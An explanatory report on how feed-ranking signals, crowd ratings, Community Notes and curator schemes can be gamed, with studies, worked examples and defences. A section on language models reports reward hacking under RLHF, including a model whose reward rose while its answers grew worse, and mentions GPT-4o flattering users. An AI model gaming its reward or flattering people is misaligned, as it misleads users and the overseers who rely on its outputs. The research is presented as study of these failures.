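Quality scores come from paid raters, classifiers trained on raters' decisions, or fixed rules. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Most platforms at the workshop gave quality scores substantial weight, and participants generally believed that many of these scores increased retention. The best public evidence for this is still the Facebook holdout and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos.

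A feed can still be poor even when surveys and quality ratings carry substantial weight in its score. In 2021 and 2022 Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. Between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic checks by the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety. The reasons included anonymous accounts and copied material. The quality terms in Facebook's score may still have kept worse posts out.

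On most platforms, only a few percent of users use the controls for hiding posts, muting words or blocking accounts. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Roughly a third of people seem to have kept whichever setting they were given, so a platform cannot assume that people who leave a setting unchanged approve of it.

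User controls can be informative even when people rarely use them. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it added predicted dislikes to the ranking, answers to the "worth your time" survey question improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

Controls such as reporting and blocking are easier to game than surveys, because anyone can use them at any time. People use them to suppress opponents, sometimes in organised groups. Cunningham and colleagues say that some platforms limit how much these signals can count, and that some have explored scoring each user's trustworthiness before acting on a report, so that some people's reports can count for more than others'.

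### What people engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people engage most with what they want to see. If they did, surveys would be redundant. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged its tone and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

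The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
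| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking was therefore slightly better than chronological order at choosing tweets people said they wanted, but worse at choosing political tweets they wanted. The difference of 0.18 is small, but it matters because Twitter's experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, which a company could easily take as proof that they liked the tweets they were shown.

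The researchers then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

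Milli and colleagues avoided much of this problem with a small change. When tweets tied, they ranked the less hostile one higher instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without increasing the share from the reader's own side. Ties were common because users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

The re-sorted feed is only a rough guide to what a platform could do. Twitter could choose from thousands of tweets instead of twenty, and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. People answering a survey may describe the reader they would like to be, so their stated preferences are not necessarily truer than the ones their behavior suggests.

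Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later studied the same platform, by then called X, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a slight match instead.

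People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and Democrats on average replied to posts that conflicted with their values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to argue, and that X then shows them more to argue with. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 961 actions by 149 people. If this explanation is right, X could improve its feed by reducing the weight on replies, even without adding surveys.

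### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Researchers can also test a new ranking without a platform's permission. Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) used a browser extension to alter desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

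Two alternatives used Google's text classifiers. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and the other also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth favoured political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, an automated method similar to bridging-based ranking. The last added news from 95 outlets, chosen with the help of outside experts' ratings.

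Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. The overall index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. This effect is small and only just statistically significant, and the team tested ten outcomes. The team found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

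Two alternatives, adding news (−0.044 standard deviations) and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (−0.042), had significant effects individually. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to make its feed less divisive without losing business. The rise on X supports this conclusion, though nobody knows why X differed.

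Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts defying stereotypes. The team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests this was because the researchers had not refined the rankings with test users and because more news about the other side may be depressing. Milli's participants had wanted fewer posts from the other side, so a feed that satisfies users may differ from one that makes them less hostile.

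Stray and his colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because journalists and politicians would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. They might do so, but they might also learn which phrases the classifier wrongly scores as compassionate. Nobody had a reason to try this when only a few thousand people saw the altered feeds. The list of 95 news outlets would be harder to exploit, since a creator cannot join it by rewording a post.

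### Three signals and a budget of ten

Whether more signals make gaming harder depends on how the platform combines them. Suppose a video's clicks, watch time and survey answers all start at the same value. Faking one point takes 1 unit of effort for clicks, 5 for watch time and 20 for survey answers, and a creator can put in 10 units in total.

| Score | What the creator fakes | Cost of one point | Rise for a budget of 10 |
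|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one third each | Clicks | 3 | 3.33 |
| Median | Clicks and watch time | 6 | 1.67 |
| Minimum | All three | 26 | 0.38 |

Under the weighted sum, the creator spends the whole budget on clicks. The other two signals help only by reducing the weight on clicks. If clicks were the only signal, the score would rise by 10. The median rises only when at least one other signal rises along with clicks, and the minimum rises only when all three do.

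Multiplying predictions, as YouTube does, gives a result between those of the sum and the median in this example. If every signal starts at 5 and the score is the cube root of their product, which keeps the scale comparable, the creator again raises only clicks, and the score rises by 2.21.

The minimum is the hardest to game here, but honest creators pay for that protection. Compare a fine documentary with a dull title and a routine video that is average in every way:

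| | Clicks | Watch time | Survey | Weighted sum | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6.33 | 8 | 3 |
| Routine video | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The documentary wins under the sum and the median but loses under the minimum. Under the minimum, its maker would gain nothing by improving the film, because only the click score counts until it catches up with the other scores. The minimum therefore pushes an honest creator towards a more clickable title, which a platform might have hoped to discourage.

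Chance errors are another drawback of using the lowest signal. If three signals have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest will on average fall 0.85 below the truth, more than twice what the cheat gained with the entire budget. A large channel with plenty of data might have errors with a standard deviation of only 0.2 and lose 0.17 on average, so the rule favours creators who are already big.

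The minimum also protects less well when a video's weakest signal is the cheapest to fake. If clicks start at 0 and the other two signals at 5, the creator can spend 5 to raise clicks to 5 and the rest on raising all three together. The minimum then rises by 5.19, while the weighted sum would still rise by only 3.33.

A more serious problem is that the signals may not be separate. Bakhshi and colleagues' survey model takes predicted engagement as an input, so a creator who fakes engagement may also raise the predicted survey answer. Suppose each unit of fake clicks in the original example also adds 0.2 to the predicted answer. Raising that prediction by one unit then costs 5 through clicks instead of 20 directly, and the same clicks also raise the click signal. A budget of 10 now raises the minimum by 1 instead of 0.38.

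Creators can also exploit sharp thresholds. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) analyses a model in which people close to a cut-off choose a low-effort trick that may fail over a real improvement that would certainly succeed but takes more effort. A boost that starts at exactly 0.76 would similarly tempt creators whose videos fall just below that line, if they could find out their videos' scores.

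### Several reward models for one language model

AI developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The language model may then learn to give answers that score well but aren't good, which is known as reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style among the signs. One defence developers have tried is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes earlier methods that use the lowest score or give less credit to answers whose scores differ between models. According to experiments discussed in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), such cautious rules can substantially reduce reward hacking, especially when the human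 preference data used in training contain many errors.

Using several reward models does not eliminate gaming. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that with *n* unbiased reward models the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many models. Adding models does not reduce the mistakes they all share. Reward models built on separately pretrained networks share fewer mistakes than ones built on the same network, but they still share some. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics problems against several evaluators improved at first, but later its reward kept rising while it got fewer answers right, as had happened with a single evaluator.

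### Giving less weight to what is easy to move

A platform can get the minimum rule's protection from a weighted sum if it sets each weight in proportion to the cost of faking that signal. In the original example, the weights would be 1/26 for clicks, 5/26 for watch time and 20/26 for survey answers. Adding a point to the score then costs 26 whichever signal the creator fakes, so a budget of 10 again buys 0.38. No other weights that add up to one would give better protection. The documentary scores 7.8 and stays ahead of the routine video. But survey answers, which platforms predict poorly, get 77% of the weight.

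Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this trade-off between using a signal and encouraging people to distort it. A simple version has one signal. Each creator has a true quality *η* and a skill at gaming *γ*, both measured from the average. The platform estimates quality by multiplying the signal *x* by a weight *β*, and creators game more when the weight is higher:

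*x* = *η* + *βγ*

The error in the estimate is then *βx* − *η* = (*β* − 1)*η* + *β*²*γ*. If quality and gaming skill are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is

(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

Taking the signal at face value (*β* = 1) gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring it (*β* = 0). The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Gaming does harm here only because some creators are better at it than others. If they all inflated the signal equally, the platform could subtract that amount from everyone's signal.

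The best weight, 0.59, is hard to keep. Once creators have adjusted to it, they game only a little, and the signal looks fairly reliable. An analyst who fits a new model to the latest data will then find that a weight of 0.74 predicts quality better. If the platform adopts that weight, creators game more and the signal gets worse, so the next model has a lower weight. After several rounds the weight settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32, which is higher than the error at 0.59 even though each update was correct for the data at hand. To do better, the platform has to commit to giving the signal less weight than the data seem to justify.

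Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents*, which Frankel and Kartik discuss, extends this model to several signals and covers how to weight each one when people differ in how well they can game it. Suppose the platform adds a survey that nobody can game but that has random error with a variance of 1. Repeatedly refitting the weights would lead to 0.59 on the original signal and 0.21 on the survey, but the best weights are 0.50 and 0.25. The platform should give the gameable signal less weight than its current accuracy suggests, and the survey more, even though the survey is noisier.

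Ball also considers an intermediary that commits to a formula for combining the signals and passes on only the total. The recipient can use the total as they like but cannot reweight the separate signals. A platform could imitate this by giving one team control of the weights and fixing them for a set period.

This advice seems to conflict with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep revising the measure as the feed changes, but a platform can follow both. It can revise its weights when a signal becomes easier to fake or when users' needs change, without raising the weight on an easily faked signal just because that signal has recently looked accurate. The signal may have looked accurate because its weight was low.

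## Ratings by the crowd and agreement across camps, 2018–2026

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank news by how much users trusted the outlet that published it. Facebook would ask users whether they knew an outlet and, if so, whether they trusted it, and would favour outlets that a broad range of people trusted. Critics doubted that ordinary users could judge the news and expected partisans to vote for their own side.

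### Which news sources people trust

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked two samples of Americans, one of 1,010 people and one of 970, how familiar they were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted each one. The sources included mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites, and sites that published plain falsehoods.

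Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but people across the political spectrum trusted them far more than hyperpartisan or false sites. With the two parties weighted equally, every mainstream outlet but one scored above all of those sites. These balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with ratings by professional fact-checkers.

The study also exposed a flaw in Facebook's plan, which counted only the answers of people who knew the outlet. Leaving out everyone else made the crowd much worse at telling good sources from bad, because the people who know a hoax site are often the ones who believe it. The table illustrates this with invented figures, assuming that nobody trusts an outlet they have never heard of.

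| Outlet | People who know it | Trust among those people | Trust among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Hoax site | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Good local paper | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

Counting everyone's ratings ranks the hoax site below the newspaper, but it also ranks the good local paper low. A platform could instead show people sample articles before asking for ratings, or have them rate articles without seeing the source.

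### When the answers count

People may answer honestly in an academic survey but not in one that affects what others see. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?*, tested this with 984 Americans, who each rated 30 sites from a list of 89. They told half the participants that Facebook would receive the overall results, with the aim of showing trusted sites to more users.

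Those participants answered in a slightly more partisan way, with a wider gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of the same site, but they still separated good sources from bad. Across both groups, mainstream sites scored about 0.74 points higher than other sites on a five-point scale. Knowing that the answers would count reduced this advantage by only 0.02 points, and the margin of error makes a reduction of more than about 0.13 unlikely. The correlation with fact-checkers' ratings was 0.87 in the uninformed group and 0.88 in the informed group.

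The ratings held up because the two parties exaggerated by similar amounts in opposite directions. If Republicans raise a site by 0.3 points and Democrats lower it by 0.3, its balanced score stays the same. If only one party makes its change, the score moves by 0.15.

A single survey cannot show what would happen under organised, repeated gaming. The participants answered once, through a market research firm, and had no way to coordinate or to learn which answers worked. None of the publishers of the 89 sites knew the survey was taking place. On a real platform, a publisher that depended on its site's trust score could repeatedly urge readers to rate the site highest and its rivals lowest.

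Epstein and colleagues argue that a platform can prevent most coordinated attacks by choosing which users to survey. If it surveys one user in a thousand, a ring of 2,000 accounts would receive only two invitations on average. This protects well against fake accounts, but less well against a campaign that reaches a large share of real users. Ratings of whole sites also cannot identify a false story from a trusted outlet.

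### Agreement between opponents

Giving Democrats and Republicans equal weight requires knowing who belongs to which party. Bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree, can infer the camps from people's past behaviour. Aviv Ovadya argued for it in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), saying that engagement ranking rewards journalists and politicians for being divisive, and that a chronological feed merely rewards whoever posts most. A bridging system would reward an article on immigration that helped each side understand the other.

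Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments that appealed to one side. For example, their language was more helpful and respectful. This was a correlation among comments written before anyone had a reason to try to appeal to both sides.

### How Community Notes scores a note

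The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, which Twitter, now X, launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a team from Stanford University and X, describe the model at its core. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

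*r̂*ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

- μ is the general level of ratings across all users and notes.
- *i*ᵤ is the user's generosity, meaning how much more readily this person calls notes helpful than others do.
- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else, and it serves as the note's score.
- *f*ᵤ is the user's viewpoint, a position on a line with zero in the middle.
- *f*ₙ is the note's slant on the same line. The product *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ is positive when user and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

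The program finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings so far, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. People who rate notes alike end up near each other on the line, which usually corresponds to political orientation.

In an invented example, two notes each get 100 ratings, of which 80 are "helpful". For both notes, 80 raters belong to a camp at *f*ᵤ = 0.5 and 20 to a camp at −0.5, and μ + *i*ᵤ is 0.2 for everyone. Everyone in the larger camp and no one in the smaller camp rates the first note "helpful". The second note gets "helpful" ratings from 80% of each camp.

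| | Approval, camp at 0.5 | Approval, camp at −0.5 | Overall approval | Slant (*f*ₙ) | Score (*i*ₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 100% | 0% | 80% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Bridging note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

For the one-sided note, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 in the first camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 in the second, which matches the ratings exactly. The model attributes most of the note's support to its slant, which leaves little to raise its score. The two notes would have tied in a simple vote.

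According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note currently needs a score of at least 0.40 and a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several further checks. One of these, listed by Selvam and colleagues, requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the line. The bridging note qualifies, while the one-sided note fails on both score and slant.

The real program also penalises large values, which is roughly like starting every note with nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With this penalty, the bridging note's score falls to 0.53. If it had only ten ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.28 and stay hidden. It would need about 25 to reach the 0.40 threshold. Whether a note is shown therefore depends on how many people have rated it as well as how much they liked it.

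### How raters gain and lose influence

X admits volunteers gradually and at random, and requires an account at least six months old with a verified phone number. At first, new members can only rate notes. They earn the right to write their own by giving ratings that match the final decisions on the notes they rate. The program also drops the ratings of people who often disagree with the final decisions.

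X chooses its trusted raters by how well their past ratings match the crowd's verdicts. This gives raters some reason to guess what others will say, and it lets a large enough group of bad raters change what counts as a good record.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the program with 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and X's published code. Some raters deliberately marked good notes as unhelpful. The program's filter removed most of these raters while they were rare. But when about 12% of raters behaved this way consistently, even without coordinating, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter stopped working and the program published only unhelpful notes.

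Even with honest raters, the simulated program withheld more than 40% of helpful notes under every realistic condition. When notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those it published were unhelpful. The second figure is hard to reconcile with evidence from X. X sometimes asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, and Laprevotte found that about 91% of their ratings of published notes were "helpful". Laprevotte also cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. The simulation is better evidence of how the core program can fail than of how often X's whole system fails.

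### Feigning a viewpoint

An attacker can also pretend to be people who disagree. Selvam and colleagues describe a two-stage method in which each fake account first rates ordinary notes as someone with a chosen viewpoint would. Once the accounts are spread along the line of viewpoints, they all rate the target note helpful, and the program counts this as agreement between opponents. EigenTrust's spies similarly earned trust by behaving well at first.

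The team simulated the first stage with 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes. A small neural network predicted each note's score and slant from its text. The accounts reached positions from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers most of the range of real users' positions. The team then calculated how many unpublished notes an attacker could push over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings.

| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
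|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

An attacker could manipulate many middling notes, but not the worst ones. Ten ratings, each from an account with its own phone number, would cost about $30.50, at roughly $3 a month for each number and 5 cents for each rating. The attacker could reuse the same accounts on other notes.

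The analysis also found that if every rater so far comes from one camp, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on the same side can raise a note's score. In another invented example, with the penalty included, ten raters at −0.5 call a note helpful, which gives it a score of 0.254. If an eleventh rater at −1 calls it unhelpful, the score rises to 0.265. A "helpful" rating from the same person would raise it only to 0.255. The score rises more after the unhelpful rating because the program estimates that the note's appeal falls towards that extreme, and so predicts that people on the other side will like it more.

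These figures cover only the core program. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. In response to the study, it added a check that uses only ratings from contributors it has asked to rate. If the score from those ratings differs too much from the overall score, X withholds the note. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, and the cost would rise to about $3,000. Epstein and colleagues proposed the same protection for trust surveys. Several of the study's researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the defences well but are not independent judges of them.

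### Voting notes down

Suppressing a note takes less skill, since attackers only have to prevent agreement. In one case described by Columbia Journalism Review, a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine reached "helpful" status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, the account behind the claim, then asked its 160,000 or more Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The timing doesn't prove the appeal was responsible, but reporters found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another one called for such votes.

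The subscribers were presumably real people with their own accounts, like Digg's hired voters. Random sampling could help, because few of the subscribers would be invited to rate the note.

In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current rules, while five accounts together could promote only 4.0%. Laprevotte proposes also publishing any note whose ratings are at least as strong, on eight separate measures, as those of five notes X has already published. This rule would let good notes through on fewer ratings, but it would also make bad ones easier to promote. With it added, one account could suppress only 5.6% of its targets, but five could promote 17.7%.

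### Notes that arrive late or never

Between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670 of 857,256 proposed notes, or about 11%. In earlier data, up to January 2025, 88% of notes were still waiting for more ratings and raters had judged only 4% unhelpful. Truong and colleagues cite a finding that for 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note, users never saw the note.

Some notes stay unpublished because the camps disagree, but many have too few raters. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met every main condition except the score. A third had good enough ratings, but too few. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. People whose notes never appear are also less likely to write more notes.

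Published notes took 26 hours on average to appear in one study and about 66 hours in another. By then most people who will see a post have seen it, and Laprevotte estimates that roughly 80% of engagement comes before the note. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that a note cuts later reshares of a misleading post by 45–62%, but if 80% of the spread has already happened, halving the rest prevents only a tenth of the total.

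Laprevotte's rule would have added 35,945 notes. Randomly chosen raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's own rule published, giving both groups 86% to 87% favourable verdicts. But for notes that both rules published, Laprevotte's was typically less than an hour faster.

### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers run AI bots that write notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight bots write half of X's notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six bots that dominate.

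Human raters still decide which notes appear, so their time becomes the scarce resource. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X rations that time. A program that writes notes must earn admission, and the number it may submit depends on how often its earlier notes succeeded. The paper's June 2026 evaluation found that AI notes added to what people contributed.

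The quota discourages floods of poor notes, but it also rewards any note that raters from both camps approve. A developer who trained a model on previously approved notes could end up with one that writes agreeable notes instead of accurate ones, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter its users. Raters who check the sources would limit this, if they have time.

### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce notes based on X's published code. By September 2025 it was publishing about 6% of proposed notes. Meta says it has found no coordinated gaming, but outsiders cannot check this the way they can on X, which releases its ratings. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features.

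Meta's Community Notes do not affect a post's ranking or income, whereas fact-checkers' verdicts could reduce its reach. But volunteers can annotate politicians' posts, which Meta exempted from fact-checking. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that they did so during the US midterms.

Meta asked its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, where it should not introduce notes. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, advised leaving out, at least at first, countries with a history of large disinformation networks and countries in crisis or conflict. During the Southport riots in Britain in 2024, five accounts that spread false claims on X drew over 430 million views, and only one of their 1,060 posts received a note. In *Community Notes PAO* (2025), a page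 updated in June 2026, Meta agreed to carry out part of the advice. In September it began tests in 16 countries, including Mexico, Argentina, El Salvador and Venezuela, according to Hutchinson's *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (2026). Bell's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reported that Meta had hinted it might stop working with fact-checkers. That could also weaken the notes, since volunteers often cite fact-checkers.

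### Bland agreement and overlooked minorities

Critics say that a rule based on agreement favours content that offends nobody. The Oversight Board heard that about half of the X notes in one study concerned soft news such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on charged political events often went unpublished. This pattern may also reflect a deliberately high standard of proof.

Ovadya answers that the aim is understanding between opponents, which an article can promote without being neutral or dull. He and Luke Thorburn later wrote of making room for "productive conflict". That is a reasonable aim, but Community Notes measures approval, which is only a proxy for understanding. The proxy works fairly well for notes because raters judge whether a note helps with a particular post. In a general feed, a picture of a kitten could win approval from both camps without helping either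 to understand the other. Ranking only political posts by approval across camps, as one feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did, excludes such pictures, but a politician could still win approval with platitudes.

The objection about minorities is more serious. Suppose two large camps each make up 45% of raters, and both believe a false note about a minority that makes up the other 10%. If members of the minority are spread evenly along the line, their objections look like noise. Because both camps share the prejudice, the note gets 90% approval and, with the same baseline of 0.2 and no penalty, a score of 0.7. The Board received some evidence of this kind of majority rule on X in India, where divisions of religion, caste, language and ethnicity overlap.

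Some experts told the Board that the program was never meant to capture every division, and that limited agreement can still yield useful context. Others said nothing technical prevented it from using several lines of disagreement at once. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra lines may pick up differences in tone or humour instead of politics. Extra lines would help a minority only if enough of its members rate notes for the program to detect their shared view. A platform could instead reserve places for minorities among the raters, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify.

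## Selected curators, 2017–2026

Reserving places for minorities among the raters would mean choosing some raters deliberately. A platform could go further and give extra weight to a whole group of people chosen for their judgment. One reason to do so is Cheng and Friedman's theorem, which shows that a ranking cannot resist fake accounts that are free to create if it treats every account alike. Another is that a person who reads a post can notice a trick that no existing signal covers, as a few of OpenAI's testers partly did with GPT-4o. Medium, a subscription site for essays and articles, ran the most informative trial. It paid outside editors to nominate stories for three years and then stopped.

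### A panel that would be hard to buy

Curators are hardest to corrupt when creators cannot choose who judges them. A design built on that idea might have five steps:

1. The platform recruits curators for each subject, appoints them for fixed terms and pays them a flat fee per judgment.
2. It sends each post to a panel drawn at random, and hides the author's name and the number of likes.
3. Each curator compares the post with another one, since people differ in how generously they use a scale from one to ten.
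4. A median or similar rule combines the answers, so that no single curator can move a score far. The result then raises or lowers the post's place in the feed.
5. Now and then the platform slips in posts that a slower, more careful panel has already judged. Curators who do badly on these lose their place.

If a creator has secretly paid six of 60 curators, and a randomly chosen panel of five decides by majority, the chance that paid curators form the majority is about 0.5%. If creators could choose which curator reviewed their posts, one bribe would be enough.

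The flat fee follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on fixed wages, since curators earn the same whether or not a post becomes popular.

The fifth step is the weakest because someone has to choose the careful panel. Comparing each curator with the majority would avoid that choice, but curators would learn to guess what the others will say, as raters do on Community Notes. Three existing proposals address this problem differently.

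### EigenKarma: starting from people you trust

EigenKarma, which volunteers presented in early 2023, builds a trust network for each user instead of relying on official curators. When a user upvotes a post, its author joins that user's network with a small weight. The author's own upvotes pass some of that weight on to other people, and so on. The program counts only upvotes from people in the viewer's network, so a post's karma differs between viewers. EigenKarma works much like TrustRank with each reader as the seed.

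In a hypothetical example, trust halves at each step and is divided in proportion to each person's upvotes. Rosa has given 60% of her upvotes to Ben, so she trusts him at 0.30. Ben has given 10% of his to Carla, so Rosa trusts Carla at 0.015. A spammer with a million upvotes from accounts outside Rosa's network doesn't affect what she sees.

The scheme treats an upvote for someone's writing as trust in their taste, though a good writer may vote carelessly. One of its developers acknowledged that a new account could upvote a single person and then see roughly whom that person trusts. An attacker could use this to work out whose upvote is worth buying.

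The team tried EigenKarma at Apart Research, Superlinear Prizes and a few other communities, through a website and a bot for the chat service Discord. Few people in such groups would gain much by cheating, so the trials were a weak test of EigenKarma's defences.

### A hidden record of foresight

*A Meritocracy of Taste*, a forum post, proposes finding curators among a platform's users, though its writer says the idea is not fully worked out. The platform would group users with similar tastes. When someone liked a post, it would check whether others in the group went on to like it too, and adjust that person's reputation accordingly. Likes from people with good reputations would then count for more. The platform would never show anyone their reputation, which the writer expects would prevent most gaming.

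Secrecy would make votes harder to sell, since a buyer could not check how much a seller's vote counted. But anyone could learn something about their vote's influence by liking an obscure post and watching whether its audience grew.

A more basic difficulty is that a respected user's like can cause the popularity it is supposed to predict. Suppose two posts are equally good, and one in ten viewers likes each. A respected user likes the first, so the platform shows it to 1,000 people and the other to 100. The first collects 100 likes and the other 10, so the respected user seems to have picked the better post. The platform could correct for this by comparing the share of viewers who liked each post, counting only those who saw it for reasons unrelated to the respected user's like.

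Even after that correction, the reputation measures skill at predicting likes. If a group tends to fall for exaggerated headlines, the user who likes those headlines first will gain influence. One commenter asked how the scheme would differ from an ordinary recommender system. It would weight people by their record, but would still predict engagement.

### Tournesol: one person, one limited vote

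On Tournesol, which a Swiss association runs, contributors compare two YouTube videos and indicate on a scale from −10 to 10 which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes the system that has produced Tournesol's scores since September 2023.

Contributors earn trust by confirming an email address at an organisation that does not hand out addresses freely, such as the World Health Organization. They can also vouch for others. The trust of user *u* is

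trust(*u*) = min{ verified(*u*) + 0.8 · Σ trust(*v*)/(5 + *k*ᵥ), 1 }

where verified(*u*) is 1 for a confirmed address and 0 otherwise. The sum covers everyone *v* who has vouched for *u*, and *k*ᵥ is the number of people *v* has vouched for. The 5 means that vouching for a second friend takes little away from the first. Because of the upper limit of 1, no one becomes more powerful than a verified user, however many admirers they have.

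A verified user who vouches for one friend gives that friend 0.8 × 1/6 ≈ 0.13 of a vote. Vouching for 1,000 fake accounts gives them about 0.8 of a vote in total. The fakes can also vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one person's vouches can add at most four times that person's own trust, so a corrupt verified user can create at most four extra votes.

Untrusted contributors can still have some say. The system limits the extra voting rights on each video to 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of those who rated it. If 20 fully trusted people have rated a video, the limit is 4, so three untrusted contributors would each get a full vote, but 1,000 fake accounts would get 0.004 of a vote each.

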